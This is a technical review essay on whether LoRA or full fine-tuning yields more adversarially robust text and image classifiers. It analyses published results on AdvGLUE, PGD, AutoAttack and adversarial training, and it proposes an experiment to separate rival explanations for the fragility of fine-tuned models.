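Full fine-tuning can produce any weight change that LoRA can, and many more. *Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact to argue that training fewer parameters makes a model less robust. The most robust model that full fine-tuning can reach is at least as robust as the best that LoRA can reach. But ordinary fine-tuning minimises the loss on unaltered data rather than maximising robustness, so either method may find a fragile solution.

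They also observe that the weight changes from light methods cluster tightly around zero, while those from full fine-tuning are more spread out. They treat the clustering as a sign of sensitivity, citing research that links robustness to flat minima. But a minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and a histogram of weight changes doesn't show that.

*ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows, however, that restricting updates need not make minima sharper. The method fine-tunes language models selectively, filtering out updates judged to be spurious and not robust. The resulting models were more robust than conventionally fine-tuned ones and ended in flatter minima. This doesn't show that LoRA helps, because ROSE chooses its updates for robustness and LoRA does not.

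The formal proof by Liu, Xu and colleagues describes how training would respond to a disturbance added to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. PGD and TextFooler change the input instead, so the proof would not cover these attacks even if it were correct.

One step of the proof is also wrong. It concerns H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves as the weights move. Take a model with two weights and

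H = [2 1; 1 2]

and suppose that a light method can change only the first weight. For a disturbance of size 1 in that weight, the proof compares the inverse of the curvature that the light method encounters, which is 1/2, with the corresponding entry of H⁻¹, which is 2/3. It requires the first number to be at least as large as the second, but 1/2 is smaller. The same holds whenever H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction: the first number can never exceed the second. The claim that light methods are more sensitive therefore depends on the experiments.

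### Fixed adversarial tests on text

Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on GLUE and tested them on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarially altered texts for the same tasks. On the unaltered texts, rank-8 LoRA was slightly more accurate on average than full fine-tuning (90.0% against 88.7% for RoBERTa-base). The table gives the percentage accuracy on the altered texts.

| Task | Base, full | Base, LoRA | Large, full | Large, LoRA |
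|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 34.6 | 39.2 | 58.7 | 56.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 39.5 | 39.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 31.5 | 27.3 | 54.5 | 51.2 |
| MNLI-MM (a second MNLI test set) | 30.0 | 19.8 | 40.2 | 38.9 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 42.1 | 37.2 | 52.6 | 58.1 |
| RTE (a smaller task like MNLI) | 41.8 | 22.2 | 69.1 | 60.5 |
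| Average | 36.6 | 30.9 | 55.4 | 54.0 |

Full fine-tuning is ahead on average for both model sizes, but much of its lead comes from RTE. Without that task, the gap shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.9 for RoBERTa-base and disappears for RoBERTa-large, where both methods average 52.7%. Nearly all the reported RTE scores are multiples of 1/81, which suggests that the test set has only 81 texts and that each one is worth 1.2 points.

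Another of their experiments fits the theory poorly. When they trained only the top layer of RoBERTa-base, the model scored 36.4% on AdvGLUE, almost the same as the 36.6% for full fine-tuning, although it was 12 points less accurate on unaltered GLUE. When they trained the top three layers, it scored only 31.8% on AdvGLUE.

They also used Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with misleading text added to the passages. They trained RoBERTa on the ordinary SQuAD data, and OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. The scores below are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference, with the adversarial score averaged over five test sets. The last column shows the drop from the ordinary to the adversarial score, as a share of the ordinary score.

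| Model | Method | Ordinary test | Adversarial tests | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | full | 82.3 | 70.1 | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | LoRA | 77.8 | 66.7 | 14.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | full | 85.7 | 74.9 | 12.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | LoRA | 82.3 | 71.1 | 13.6% |
| OPT-13B | full | 74.1 | 62.4 | 15.9% |
| OPT-13B | LoRA | 75.3 | 61.5 | 18.3% |

Full fine-tuning has the higher adversarial score in every comparison. For RoBERTa-base, this is entirely because full fine-tuning learned the task better, since LoRA lost a slightly smaller share of its score on the adversarial tests. For OPT-13B, LoRA did better on the ordinary test but worse on the adversarial ones, which is the clearest case here of full fine-tuning giving a more robust model at similar accuracy. Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 16 or 32 changed RoBERTa's adversarial scores by at most 1.5 points.

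### Attacks made for each model

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked each model separately rather than testing every model on the same altered texts. They trained three language models on IMDB film reviews with and without LoRA. Their white-box attack uses gradients to find an influential word, replaces it with the similar word that should raise the loss most, and then repeats this for further words.

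| Model | ASR without LoRA | ASR with LoRA | Robust accuracy without LoRA | Robust accuracy with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million parameters | 83.5% | 83.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 18.6% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 16.5% | 16.8% | 77.4% | 76.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) differed by less than half a percentage point between LoRA and full fine-tuning in all three cases. Storing T5's weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits changed its ASR more, with results between 81.3% and 83.1%. The choice of model affected ASR far more than either the fine-tuning method or the precision.

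This is the closest match between the methods in any of these studies, but it covers only one dataset and one attack. An ASR below 20% on film reviews is also low, given that TextFooler overturned most of BERT's correct answers on the same dataset. OPT may be much harder to fool, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. An attack that rarely works could hide a real difference between the methods. Some of the word swaps also damage the text. In one published example, "messed up" becomes "eventhough up".

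*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ajinkya More as finding that methods like LoRA resist noisy and adversarial text better than full fine-tuning does.

### Learning rate and stopping point

Li and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 5 to 17 times the full fine-tuning rate on four of the five datasets, but half the full fine-tuning rate on Stanford Dogs. No single learning rate for both methods would therefore have given a fair comparison on all five.

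Robustness rises and then falls during fine-tuning, and the learning rate affects how far along this curve a model is after a given number of steps. A difference in robustness at a given step can therefore come entirely from the learning rate rather than the method. Suppose LoRA and full fine-tuning would follow the same curve on Caltech-256, but a low learning rate makes LoRA move along it at half the speed. At step 300, LoRA would look less robust because full fine-tuning would be nearer the peak. At step 800, LoRA would look more robust because it would have just reached the peak, while full fine-tuning would be well past it.

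A model trained with too low a learning rate can also end up worse at the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues list learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00003 for RoBERTa and no separate ones for LoRA. If they used those rates for both methods, LoRA was probably undertrained on SQuAD, which would explain why RoBERTa-base scored 4.5 points lower with LoRA on unaltered passages.

Most practitioners keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did for these tests. On Caltech-256, accuracy was still rising after robustness had peaked, so choosing a checkpoint this way would normally yield a fragile one. The fall in robustness from 25% to 10% within a run is larger than most of the gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning in these studies. Stopping early might improve robustness more than switching methods, but with some loss of accuracy.

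### The measure and the attack

Ruan and colleagues had no fully fine-tuned model, but their comparison of LoRA with linear probing shows how the choice of measure can decide the winner. They concluded that linear probing is more robust because its accuracy fell by fewer points under attack. On their group of structured tasks, such as counting objects or judging distances, PGD had this effect:

| Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost | ASR |
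|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 35.9% | 5.1% | 30.8 | about 86% |
| LoRA | 55.1% | 18.9% | 36.2 | about 66% |

Linear probing lost fewer points only because it had fewer to lose. By robust accuracy and by ASR, LoRA is clearly better.

The strength of the attack can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models classify every test image correctly. In the first, half the images are 0.5 brightness levels from a wrong answer and the other half are 3 levels away. In the second, every image is 1.5 levels away. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 1 level fools the first model on half the images and never fools the second. If the limit is 2 levels, the attacker still fools the first model on half the images but fools the second on all of them. Li and colleagues tested only one limit, so their ranking of methods may not hold at others.

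Even at a fixed limit, different attacks can favour different methods. Ruan and colleagues also used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step where PGD takes several small ones. On the structured tasks, bottleneck modules had higher robust accuracy than LoRA under FGSM (19.5% against 17.1%) but lower under PGD (18.0% against 18.9%). LoRA's robust accuracy was also higher under PGD than under FGSM, which is a warning sign because a repeated attack should normally find more errors than a single step. The PGD attack took only five steps, so it may have missed many changes that would have fooled the models.

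Fixed tests such as AdvGLUE have a related weakness, since their altered texts were not made for the model being tested. In image tests by Ruan and colleagues, the LoRA model classified 32.0% of images correctly when PGD targeted it directly, but 50.8% on average when the images had been altered to fool models trained by the other methods. Images made against one type of bottleneck module were also particularly effective against the other type. A fixed test can therefore favour whichever method produces models least like those its makers attacked, even if direct attacks would fool all the models equally often.

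## Is forgetting what makes fine-tuned models easier to attack?

Forgetting can explain why a fine-tuned model is easier to attack, but only if the base model had some robustness, fine-tuning removed it, and preserving the base model's behaviour would keep it. The first condition mostly rules out ordinary image models, which have almost no robustness to the attacks researchers usually use.

The first condition is awkward to test because a base model has no classification head for the new task. Researchers therefore attack the model after linear probing, which trains a new head and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Any robustness on the new task then depends on those features.

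### Did the base model have any robustness to lose?

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier that had ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and a new head for CIFAR-10. It classified 83.05% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The weights below the head had not changed, so forgetting did not contribute to the failure.

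Newer models do no better. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that a ViT-Base without adversarial training has 96.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 0.00% under each of four attacks at 8/255, including AutoAttack. Fine-tuning can't make such a model any easier to attack at that strength, because its accuracy is already zero.

Models have more robustness to lose under weaker attacks. When Li and colleagues tested attacks at 1/255, robust accuracy on Caltech-256 rose to about 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell. Text models also have robustness to lose. In the study by Turbal and colleagues, word swaps overturned 35% to 68% of the baseline models' correct answers, depending on the model and dataset. But neither study measured how much of this robustness came from pretraining.

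### What happens to a robust base?

An adversarially trained base model is a better test. Shafahi and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100, where it reached 22.76% robust accuracy at 8/255. When they froze its features and trained a new head on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.70%.

They then trained all the weights except the batch-normalisation parameters, with a penalty added to the loss. The penalty is a constant λ times the distance between an image's features in the network being trained and its features in the robust base model. A larger λ preserves more of the base model's behaviour. The last column below follows from the other two.

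| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 99% |
| All layers, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 95% |
| All layers, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 81% |
| All layers, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 78% |
| All layers, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 75% |
| Head only | 72.05% | 17.70% | 75% |

The robust base became about as fragile as an ordinary model when there was almost no penalty. With λ = 0.005, it kept nearly all the robust accuracy of the frozen features and was 7 points more accurate. All three conditions therefore hold for full fine-tuning in this experiment. *CARTL* (2021) reports a similar trade-off, in which fine-tuning more layers of a robust network keeps raising accuracy but lowers robustness until it is negligible.

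Even so, forgetting may not be the mechanism, because the penalty discourages the network both from losing its old robust features and from learning new fragile ones. Suppose an image has one robust feature with value 1 and 100 fragile features with value 0.1 each. The classifier is correct if the weighted sum of these features is positive, and the attacker can lower each feature by 0.2.

| Model | Weight on the robust feature | Weight on each fragile feature | Score | Score under attack |
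|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Robust feature forgotten | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| Robust feature kept, fragile ones added | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | −1.2 |

Both fine-tuned models fail under attack, but the last one has forgotten nothing. It would still be robust on an old task that uses only the robust feature. Measuring robustness on the new task alone therefore can't show whether a model has forgotten anything.

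### LoRA and full fine-tuning from a robust base

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared six ways of fine-tuning models that had either ordinary or adversarial pretraining. The methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA on two of the attention matrices, bottleneck modules, training only the bias terms, linear probing, and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable tokens to each layer's input. The main models were the vision transformers ViT-Base and Swin-Base, pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

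When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the robust bases on unaltered images, every method kept some robustness, but the amount varied widely. On Caltech-256, linear probing kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method at similar clean accuracy. They also calculated how much of each model's robustness after adversarial fine-tuning came from the adversarial examples in that stage. For Swin on Caltech-256, the share was 99% for full fine-tuning, 78% for prompt tuning and 13% for linear probing. Given the robust accuracies they report, fine-tuning on unaltered images must have left about 0.5%, 12% and 47% respectively. LoRA can have kept no more than about 27%.

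LoRA and linear probing both freeze the base weights, yet LoRA lost at least 20 points of robustness that linear probing kept, so freezing those weights was not enough to preserve robustness. LoRA's adapters still change the model's features, which linear probing leaves unchanged. On CIFAR-10, linear probing had no clear advantage in robustness and was less accurate, probably because the ImageNet features suited those small images less well.

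The robustness a model inherits is also limited by the attacks its base was trained to resist. The robust base was trained against changes of 4/255. After adversarial linear probing on Stanford Dogs, it classified 73.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack at that strength, but only 30.9% at 8/255.

Standard bases did much worse. Even with adversarial fine-tuning, none of the light methods reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from a standard base, and full fine-tuning was the best of the six methods. Starting from CLIP, which had ordinary pretraining on a much larger dataset, did not help.

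### A better start for the classification head

Hua and colleagues then changed how they initialised the new head, using a method they call robust linear initialisation. They froze the robust base, trained only the head on adversarial examples, and used the result as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of the rest. The table gives averages over five datasets with Swin, under PGD at 8/255.

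| Method | Accuracy, random head | Accuracy, robust head | Robust accuracy, random head | Robust accuracy, robust head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.3% | 84.0% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| LoRA | 77.7% | 81.4% | 42.2% | 44.4% |

The better head raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points for full fine-tuning and 2.2 for LoRA. This is consistent with a random head harming the pretrained features and frozen base weights limiting the harm. But much of the difference comes from Stanford Dogs, where the gains were 20.8 and 7.5 points. Without that dataset, the gains shrink to 2.6 and 0.9.

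Full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs also gave an odd result. The model had the same clean accuracy as the linear probe it started from, 91.55%, and identical scores under AutoAttack at both strengths. Hua and colleagues kept the version with the best validation performance, which on this dataset was apparently a model that had hardly changed, so the large gain there seems to come from preserving the base model.

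Starting from a head trained on unaltered images also helped. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached 49.1% robust accuracy from a random head, 52.9% from a head trained on unaltered images and 55.4% from a robust head. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on training the head on adversarial examples.

Later work supports the importance of a robust base but has not settled how it helps. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned robust Swin models on examples made with FGSM, the single-step attack. Such training can collapse, leaving a model that resists FGSM but not PGD. Full fine-tuning was stable at a perturbation size of 8/255 but collapsed at 16/255, whereas linear probing stayed stable at 32/255. They suggest that training fewer parameters limits how far the features can move. They also tested bias-only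 training and bottleneck modules, but not LoRA.

### Forgetting in language models

In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that adversarial fine-tuning makes forgetting worse. Altered sentences differ from the text a model saw in pretraining, so learning to handle them may pull the model further from its starting point. Adversarial fine-tuning also tends to need more training steps. Dong and colleagues showed that BERT's weights moved steadily further from their pretrained values during training, and moved further when the loss put more emphasis on robustness.

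Robust informative fine-tuning (RIFT) is meant to reduce forgetting by preserving the pretrained model's features rather than its weights. In each batch of texts with the same label, it trains the model to match its features for an altered text to a frozen pretrained copy's features for the original, rather than to the copy's features for the other texts. Comparing only texts with the same label lets the model keep information about each text while still learning to separate the labels.

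Dong and colleagues tested the models with two word-swapping attacks, Genetic and PWWS, on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a task like MNLI. These are the robust accuracies.

| Model, dataset and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB, Genetic | 38.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 40.7% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, Genetic | 42.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
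| RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | 45.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI, Genetic | 40.1% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| BERT, SNLI, PWWS | 19.4% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, Genetic | 43.4% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, PWWS | 20.4% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

RIFT improved on adversarial fine-tuning every time, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Adversarial fine-tuning had added 18 to 60 points, so the forgetting that RIFT prevents can account for only a small part of the robustness these models lacked. A simpler remedy, which penalised distance from the pretrained weights, gave lower robust accuracy than plain adversarial fine-tuning in six of the eight comparisons, so keeping weights close didn't reliably help. This result also weakens Dong and colleagues' evidence of forgetting, which was the distance between weights.

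*Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021) argues that training small added modules reduces forgetting because the adapted model stays close to the pretrained one. It also reports better adversarial robustness, but the two improvements could have separate causes.

A more recent experiment shows that a model can forget a task without becoming easier to attack on it. When Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on three kinds of bias in turn, it lost about 8 points of accuracy on hate speech, the first task. A2T's success rate on that task also fell, from 30.6% to 21.6%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%. The share of texts that the model classified correctly but the attack could overturn fell from about 24% to 15%, which roughly matches the lost accuracy. The model seems to have forgotten mainly answers that the attack could already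 overturn.

Some of the change could be noise. On gender bias, the last task, the attack's success rate was 30.5% in one evaluation and 33.1% in the final one, although the model was trained on no further task in between. The 9-point fall on hate speech is much larger than that 2.6-point difference. It shows that a model can get worse at a task while becoming harder to attack on it, though forgetting pretrained features could still make a new task easier to attack.

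### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues favour the explanation that a model gains the last few points of accuracy by learning non-robust features from the new data. The base model's robust features may all survive this, as in the example with 100 fragile features.

Shortcut learning is similar, but a shortcut can be obvious. A film-review classifier might rely on the word "boring", which an attacker can replace with "tedious" without changing the reviewer's opinion. LoRA and full fine-tuning can both learn such a rule, since the pattern is in the training data.

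Turbal and colleagues also mention "false memories", misleading associations that earlier training leaves behind. A model trained first on hate speech might learn that insults signal bias and then apply that rule to political articles, where it works less well. LoRA doesn't prevent this if the first adapter stays in use or is merged into the base weights.

A fourth explanation blames the random classification head, which starts sending gradients into the pretrained layers before it has learned anything useful.

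### How a random head distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a network with two linear layers. The first, W, turns an input x into features, and the head, v, turns the features into one number, f = vᵀWx. If the correct answer is y and the loss is (f − y)², then:

gradient for W = 2(f − y) v xᵀ

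At the start of training, f is wrong even if the features are perfect, because the head v is random. This error gives W a nonzero gradient, so training changes the features, moving them along v, which is a random direction at first. The head adjusts as the features move, and training ends once the two layers together give the right answers on the training data.

Because of the factor xᵀ, W changes only in directions spanned by the training inputs. An input orthogonal to all of them keeps its old features, but the head is now fitted to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

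A small example has two inputs and one feature. The correct answer is always x1 + x2 and the pretrained layer is W = (1, 1), so the feature already equals the correct answer and the ideal head is 1. The model trains only on the input (1, 0), in very small steps, until its answer there is exactly 1. The LoRA version uses a rank-1 adapter with s = 1 and A fixed, so only B and the head train. The last column shows how far an attacker can move the output by changing each input by up to 0.1.

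| Training | Head at the start | Output on (0, 1), correct answer 1 | Largest change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | any | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.179 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 1.82 | 0.282 |
| LoRA, A = (0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.192 |
| LoRA, A = (0.6, 0.3) | 2 | 1.27 | 0.227 |
| LoRA, A = (0.6, −0.3) | 2 | 1.82 | 0.282 |

Every model in the table fits its training input perfectly. Full fine-tuning distorts the model's answer to the other input, by an amount that depends on the head's initialisation. The model becomes more sensitive to an attack with one initial head and less sensitive with the other. Distortion therefore makes the model wrong on unfamiliar inputs without necessarily making it easier to attack.

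Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on natural shifts in the data, not attacks. Across ten shifted datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%, although full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data. Training the head first and then the whole network was the most accurate on both kinds of data, averaging 68.9% on the shifted datasets. On one dataset of animal photographs, the features of familiar images moved about one-seventeenth as far when the head was trained first.

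Li and colleagues found the reverse on DomainNet, where full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on unfamiliar styles. They used a different base model, and Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts an advantage for linear probing only when the pretrained features already suit the task well.

A random head also can't explain the collapse that Shafahi and colleagues saw in their robust base. They trained only the head for the first half of training, yet robust accuracy still fell to 0.61% when the penalty was negligible.

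### How far do LoRA's frozen weights limit the distortion?

LoRA freezes W0, so the head's misleading gradients can't change it, but the features the head receives depend on both W0 and the adapter. Because B starts at zero, those features hardly change at first, and the head can begin learning from them much as in linear probing. In the table, the draw A = (0.1, 0.6) responds so weakly to the training input that nearly all the learning happens in the head. A higher learning rate for the adapter, which LoRA often needs, shortens the period in which the features stay nearly fixed.

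The other two draws show that the protection is not guaranteed. With A = (0.6, −0.3), LoRA is about as distorted as full fine-tuning. The rank limit may not help much either. In Kumar and colleagues' network, the gradient for W, summed over all training examples, is v multiplied by a single row, so it has rank 1. Even a rank-1 adapter could make the same change if its A pointed in the right direction.

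The explanations therefore predict different things when LoRA and full fine-tuning are equally accurate on the new task.

| Explanation | Prediction for LoRA | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features forgotten | more robust only if it changes the old features less | preserving the old features |
| Non-robust features learned | about as fragile | adversarial training or stopping early |
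| Shortcuts learned | about as fragile | training data without the shortcut |
| False associations from an earlier stage | about as fragile, unless the earlier adapter is discarded | skipping the earlier stage |
| Features distorted by a random head | usually less distorted, with an uncertain effect on attacks | training the head first |

### An experiment to separate them

Li and colleagues suggested tracking robustness on both the pretraining data and the new data. A fuller experiment could start from one of Hua and colleagues' robust ImageNet models, with ImageNet as the old task and Caltech-256 as the new one. Researchers would fine-tune it on unaltered Caltech-256 images with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They would tune the learning rate separately for each method and repeat the runs with several seeds. Half the runs would start with a random head and half with a trained one. They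 would then compare checkpoints with equal accuracy on Caltech-256.

The researchers would then attack every model on both tasks, using the original head for ImageNet. They should also test a refitted ImageNet head, because the model may still have the old features in a form that the original head can't use. They need to measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and ASR in each test.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. When Shafahi and colleagues put five extra layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet model, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD seemed to rise from zero to 6.61%, but an attack with a different loss reduced it to 0.00%. AutoAttack includes attacks that avoid this problem.

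Next, the researchers would shrink the change that fine-tuning made:

W(λ) = W0 + λΔW

For LoRA, ΔW is the scaled adapter, sBA. For full fine-tuning, it is the difference between the final and original weights. Researchers would refit the Caltech-256 head on unaltered images at each value of λ between 1 and 0, so that a mismatched head isn't mistaken for a loss of robustness. Both methods return to linear probing on the same base at λ = 0, so the informative results are those at intermediate values.

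If the model forgot robust features, shrinking the adapter should make attacks on ImageNet and Caltech-256 less effective over the same range of λ. If it learned non-robust features or shortcuts, ImageNet could be nearly as robust at λ = 1 as at λ = 0, while Caltech-256 becomes harder to attack only as the model loses the accuracy it gained from fine-tuning. Training on data without a suspected shortcut would distinguish shortcuts from non-robust features. If the random head causes the loss of robustness, runs that started with a trained head should lose much less, and starting with a trained head should help full fine-tuning more than LoRA.

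Robustness on both tasks could also fall together because the old head picks up the new fragile features. Additional runs could check this by mixing adversarial ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, which should keep the old task robust while the model learns the new one. If the model remained just as easy to attack on Caltech-256, forgetting could not be the main cause. If it became harder to attack, the result would be less clear, because adversarial training on ImageNet might directly improve robustness on Caltech-256.

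## Can a model be made robust by training only a LoRA adapter?

Training only a LoRA adapter can give a model most of the robustness of full adversarial training. An ordinary vision transformer gets every CIFAR-10 image wrong under a standard attack. Adversarial training of a LoRA adapter raises the model's robust accuracy to between 39% and 47%, depending on the study, and full adversarial training usually does a few points better. It is less clear whether that gap comes from LoRA's low rank or from poorly chosen training settings.

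### Adversarial training with frozen base weights

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand attacks on itself. It solves two problems at once:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner search, usually PGD, looks for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on each training image. The outer update then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The new weights have different weak points, so each round repeats the search.

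The earlier example with one robust feature and 100 fragile ones shows how training on attacked images helps. With a weight of 0.2 on each fragile feature, the classifier scored 3 on the unaltered image but −1.2 under attack. An ordinary training step adds a multiple of the unaltered image to the weights, which increases the weights on the fragile features. With a multiple of 0.1, the score under attack falls to −1.22. The attack changes each fragile feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so the same step on the attacked image reduces those weights. One such step raises the score under attack to −1.04, and after eight the score is positive.

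Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write the LoRA version as

min over A and B, max over δ, of f(W0 + BA, δ)

Using LoRA in adversarial training changes only the outer update, which now trains just the adapter. The inner search for adversarial examples still passes gradients through the whole network, including the frozen weights. Because B starts at zero, the first adversarial examples are exactly those that fool the base model. Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that a simple version of the procedure converges to a point where the gradient is nearly zero if, among other conditions, the loss has a single peak as the perturbation δ varies. The model at that point may be less robust than one that full training can reach.

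### Adapters in more layers

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, started from a ViT-Base pretrained normally on ImageNet. They trained it for 40 passes over CIFAR-10, using only adversarial images from a 10-step PGD attack, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. In the plain LoRA version, they put rank-32 adapters on three attention matrices per layer and on the feed-forward layers. They then added adapters to the classification head and to the patch embedding, the first layer, which turns patches of pixels into features. FullLoRA uses all of these adapters, with a normalisation step inside each one.

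| What they trained | Parameters trained | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% | 41.7% |
| Plain LoRA | 4.72 million | 84.11% | 45.13% | 46.3% |
| LoRA, also on the head | 4.74 million | 84.36% | 45.59% | 46.0% |
| LoRA, also on the patch embedding | 4.74 million | 84.21% | 45.67% | 45.8% |
| LoRA, also on both | 4.77 million | 85.55% | 46.26% | 45.9% |
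| FullLoRA (average of five runs) | 4.85 million | 87.16% | 46.97% | 46.1% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and barely changes among the LoRA models. FullLoRA's higher robust accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from classifying more unaltered images correctly. Attacks overturn about the same share of correct answers with FullLoRA as with plain LoRA, and a larger share than with full training.

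Plain LoRA fell further behind on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it reached 22.53% robust accuracy, compared with 27.49% for full training and 25.80% for FullLoRA. On ImageNet, it reached 42.32%, compared with 47.39% for full training and 45.17% for FullLoRA.

LoRA can save only limited time in adversarial training, because a 10-step search for adversarial examples takes ten forward and backward passes through the whole network before each weight update. Yuan and colleagues needed 8.1 hours on CIFAR-10 with plain LoRA and 11.2 with full training. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in their own code, with 7.1 hours for LoRA and 4.9 for full training. Peak memory fell only from 6.55 to 6.13 GiB with LoRA.

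### Why normalisation might matter

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in its input, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a trained scale and adds a trained bias. ViT-Base does this before every attention and feed-forward block. Plain LoRA freezes these scales and biases, but Yuan and colleagues found that they differed particularly strongly between an ordinary ViT-Base and an adversarially trained one.

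A low-rank adapter can't easily make up for frozen scales. Multiplying each of a layer's 768 inputs by its own factor has the same effect as multiplying the columns of W0 by those factors. If c is the list of factors, the change is

ΔW = W0 · diag(c − 1)

This can have full rank, although 768 numbers are enough to specify it.

FullLoRA gives each adapter a new, trainable normalisation:

h = W0x + BA · LN(x)

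The adapter can now learn its own scales. But W0 still receives the old x, and the adapter's output still lies in the span of B's r columns, so the extra step does not remove the rank limit. The step also prevents merging the adapter into W0, because it divides by a standard deviation that differs between inputs, and no fixed matrix can reproduce that.

In the table above, normalisation accounts for about 0.7 points of FullLoRA's 1.8-point gain over plain LoRA. Other groups have not reliably reproduced this benefit. Wang and colleagues found that the normalised adapters beat plain LoRA by 0.4 points on ViT-Base and matched it on Swin-Base, but trailed it by 0.6 to 0.7 points with two other adversarial training objectives.

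### The effect of rank

FullLoRA's robust accuracy was 45.10% at rank 8, 45.82% at rank 16, 46.94% at rank 32 and 47.12% at rank 64. Doubling the rank from 32 to 64 added only 0.18 points and left the model 1.1 points behind full training. Either closing that gap requires a much higher rank, or something other than rank limits the adapter. *Elytra* (2025), which is weaker evidence on this question, reports that rank had little effect on accuracy under AutoAttack when LoRA adapters repaired a vision transformer trained on street-level images.

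### Three measurements of the same gap

Two other groups repeated the comparison of LoRA and full training with ViT-Base on CIFAR-10: Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, and Wang and colleagues. All three groups trained for 40 epochs and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Study | Method | Learning rate | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
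|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | full | 0.1 | 82.83% | 48.26% | 41.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | LoRA | 5 | 84.11% | 45.13% | 46.3% |
| Lv and colleagues | full | 0.1 | 87.22% | 48.55% | 44.3% |
| Lv and colleagues | LoRA | 0.1 | 87.87% | 47.25% | 46.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | full | 0.04 | 85.04% | 41.16% | 51.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | LoRA | 0.04 | 79.51% | 38.63% | 51.4% |

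LoRA has lower robust accuracy than full training in all three studies, by 1.3 to 3.1 points, but for different reasons. In the first two, LoRA is slightly more accurate on unaltered images but easier to attack. In the third, the two methods are equally easy to attack, and LoRA has lower robust accuracy because it is 5.5 points less accurate on unaltered images, which could be a sign of undertraining.

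The gap that Lv and colleagues found may be small partly because their adapters were larger. They report a rank of 16 but count 9.40 million trainable parameters for FullLoRA, nearly four times as many as Yuan and colleagues count at that rank.

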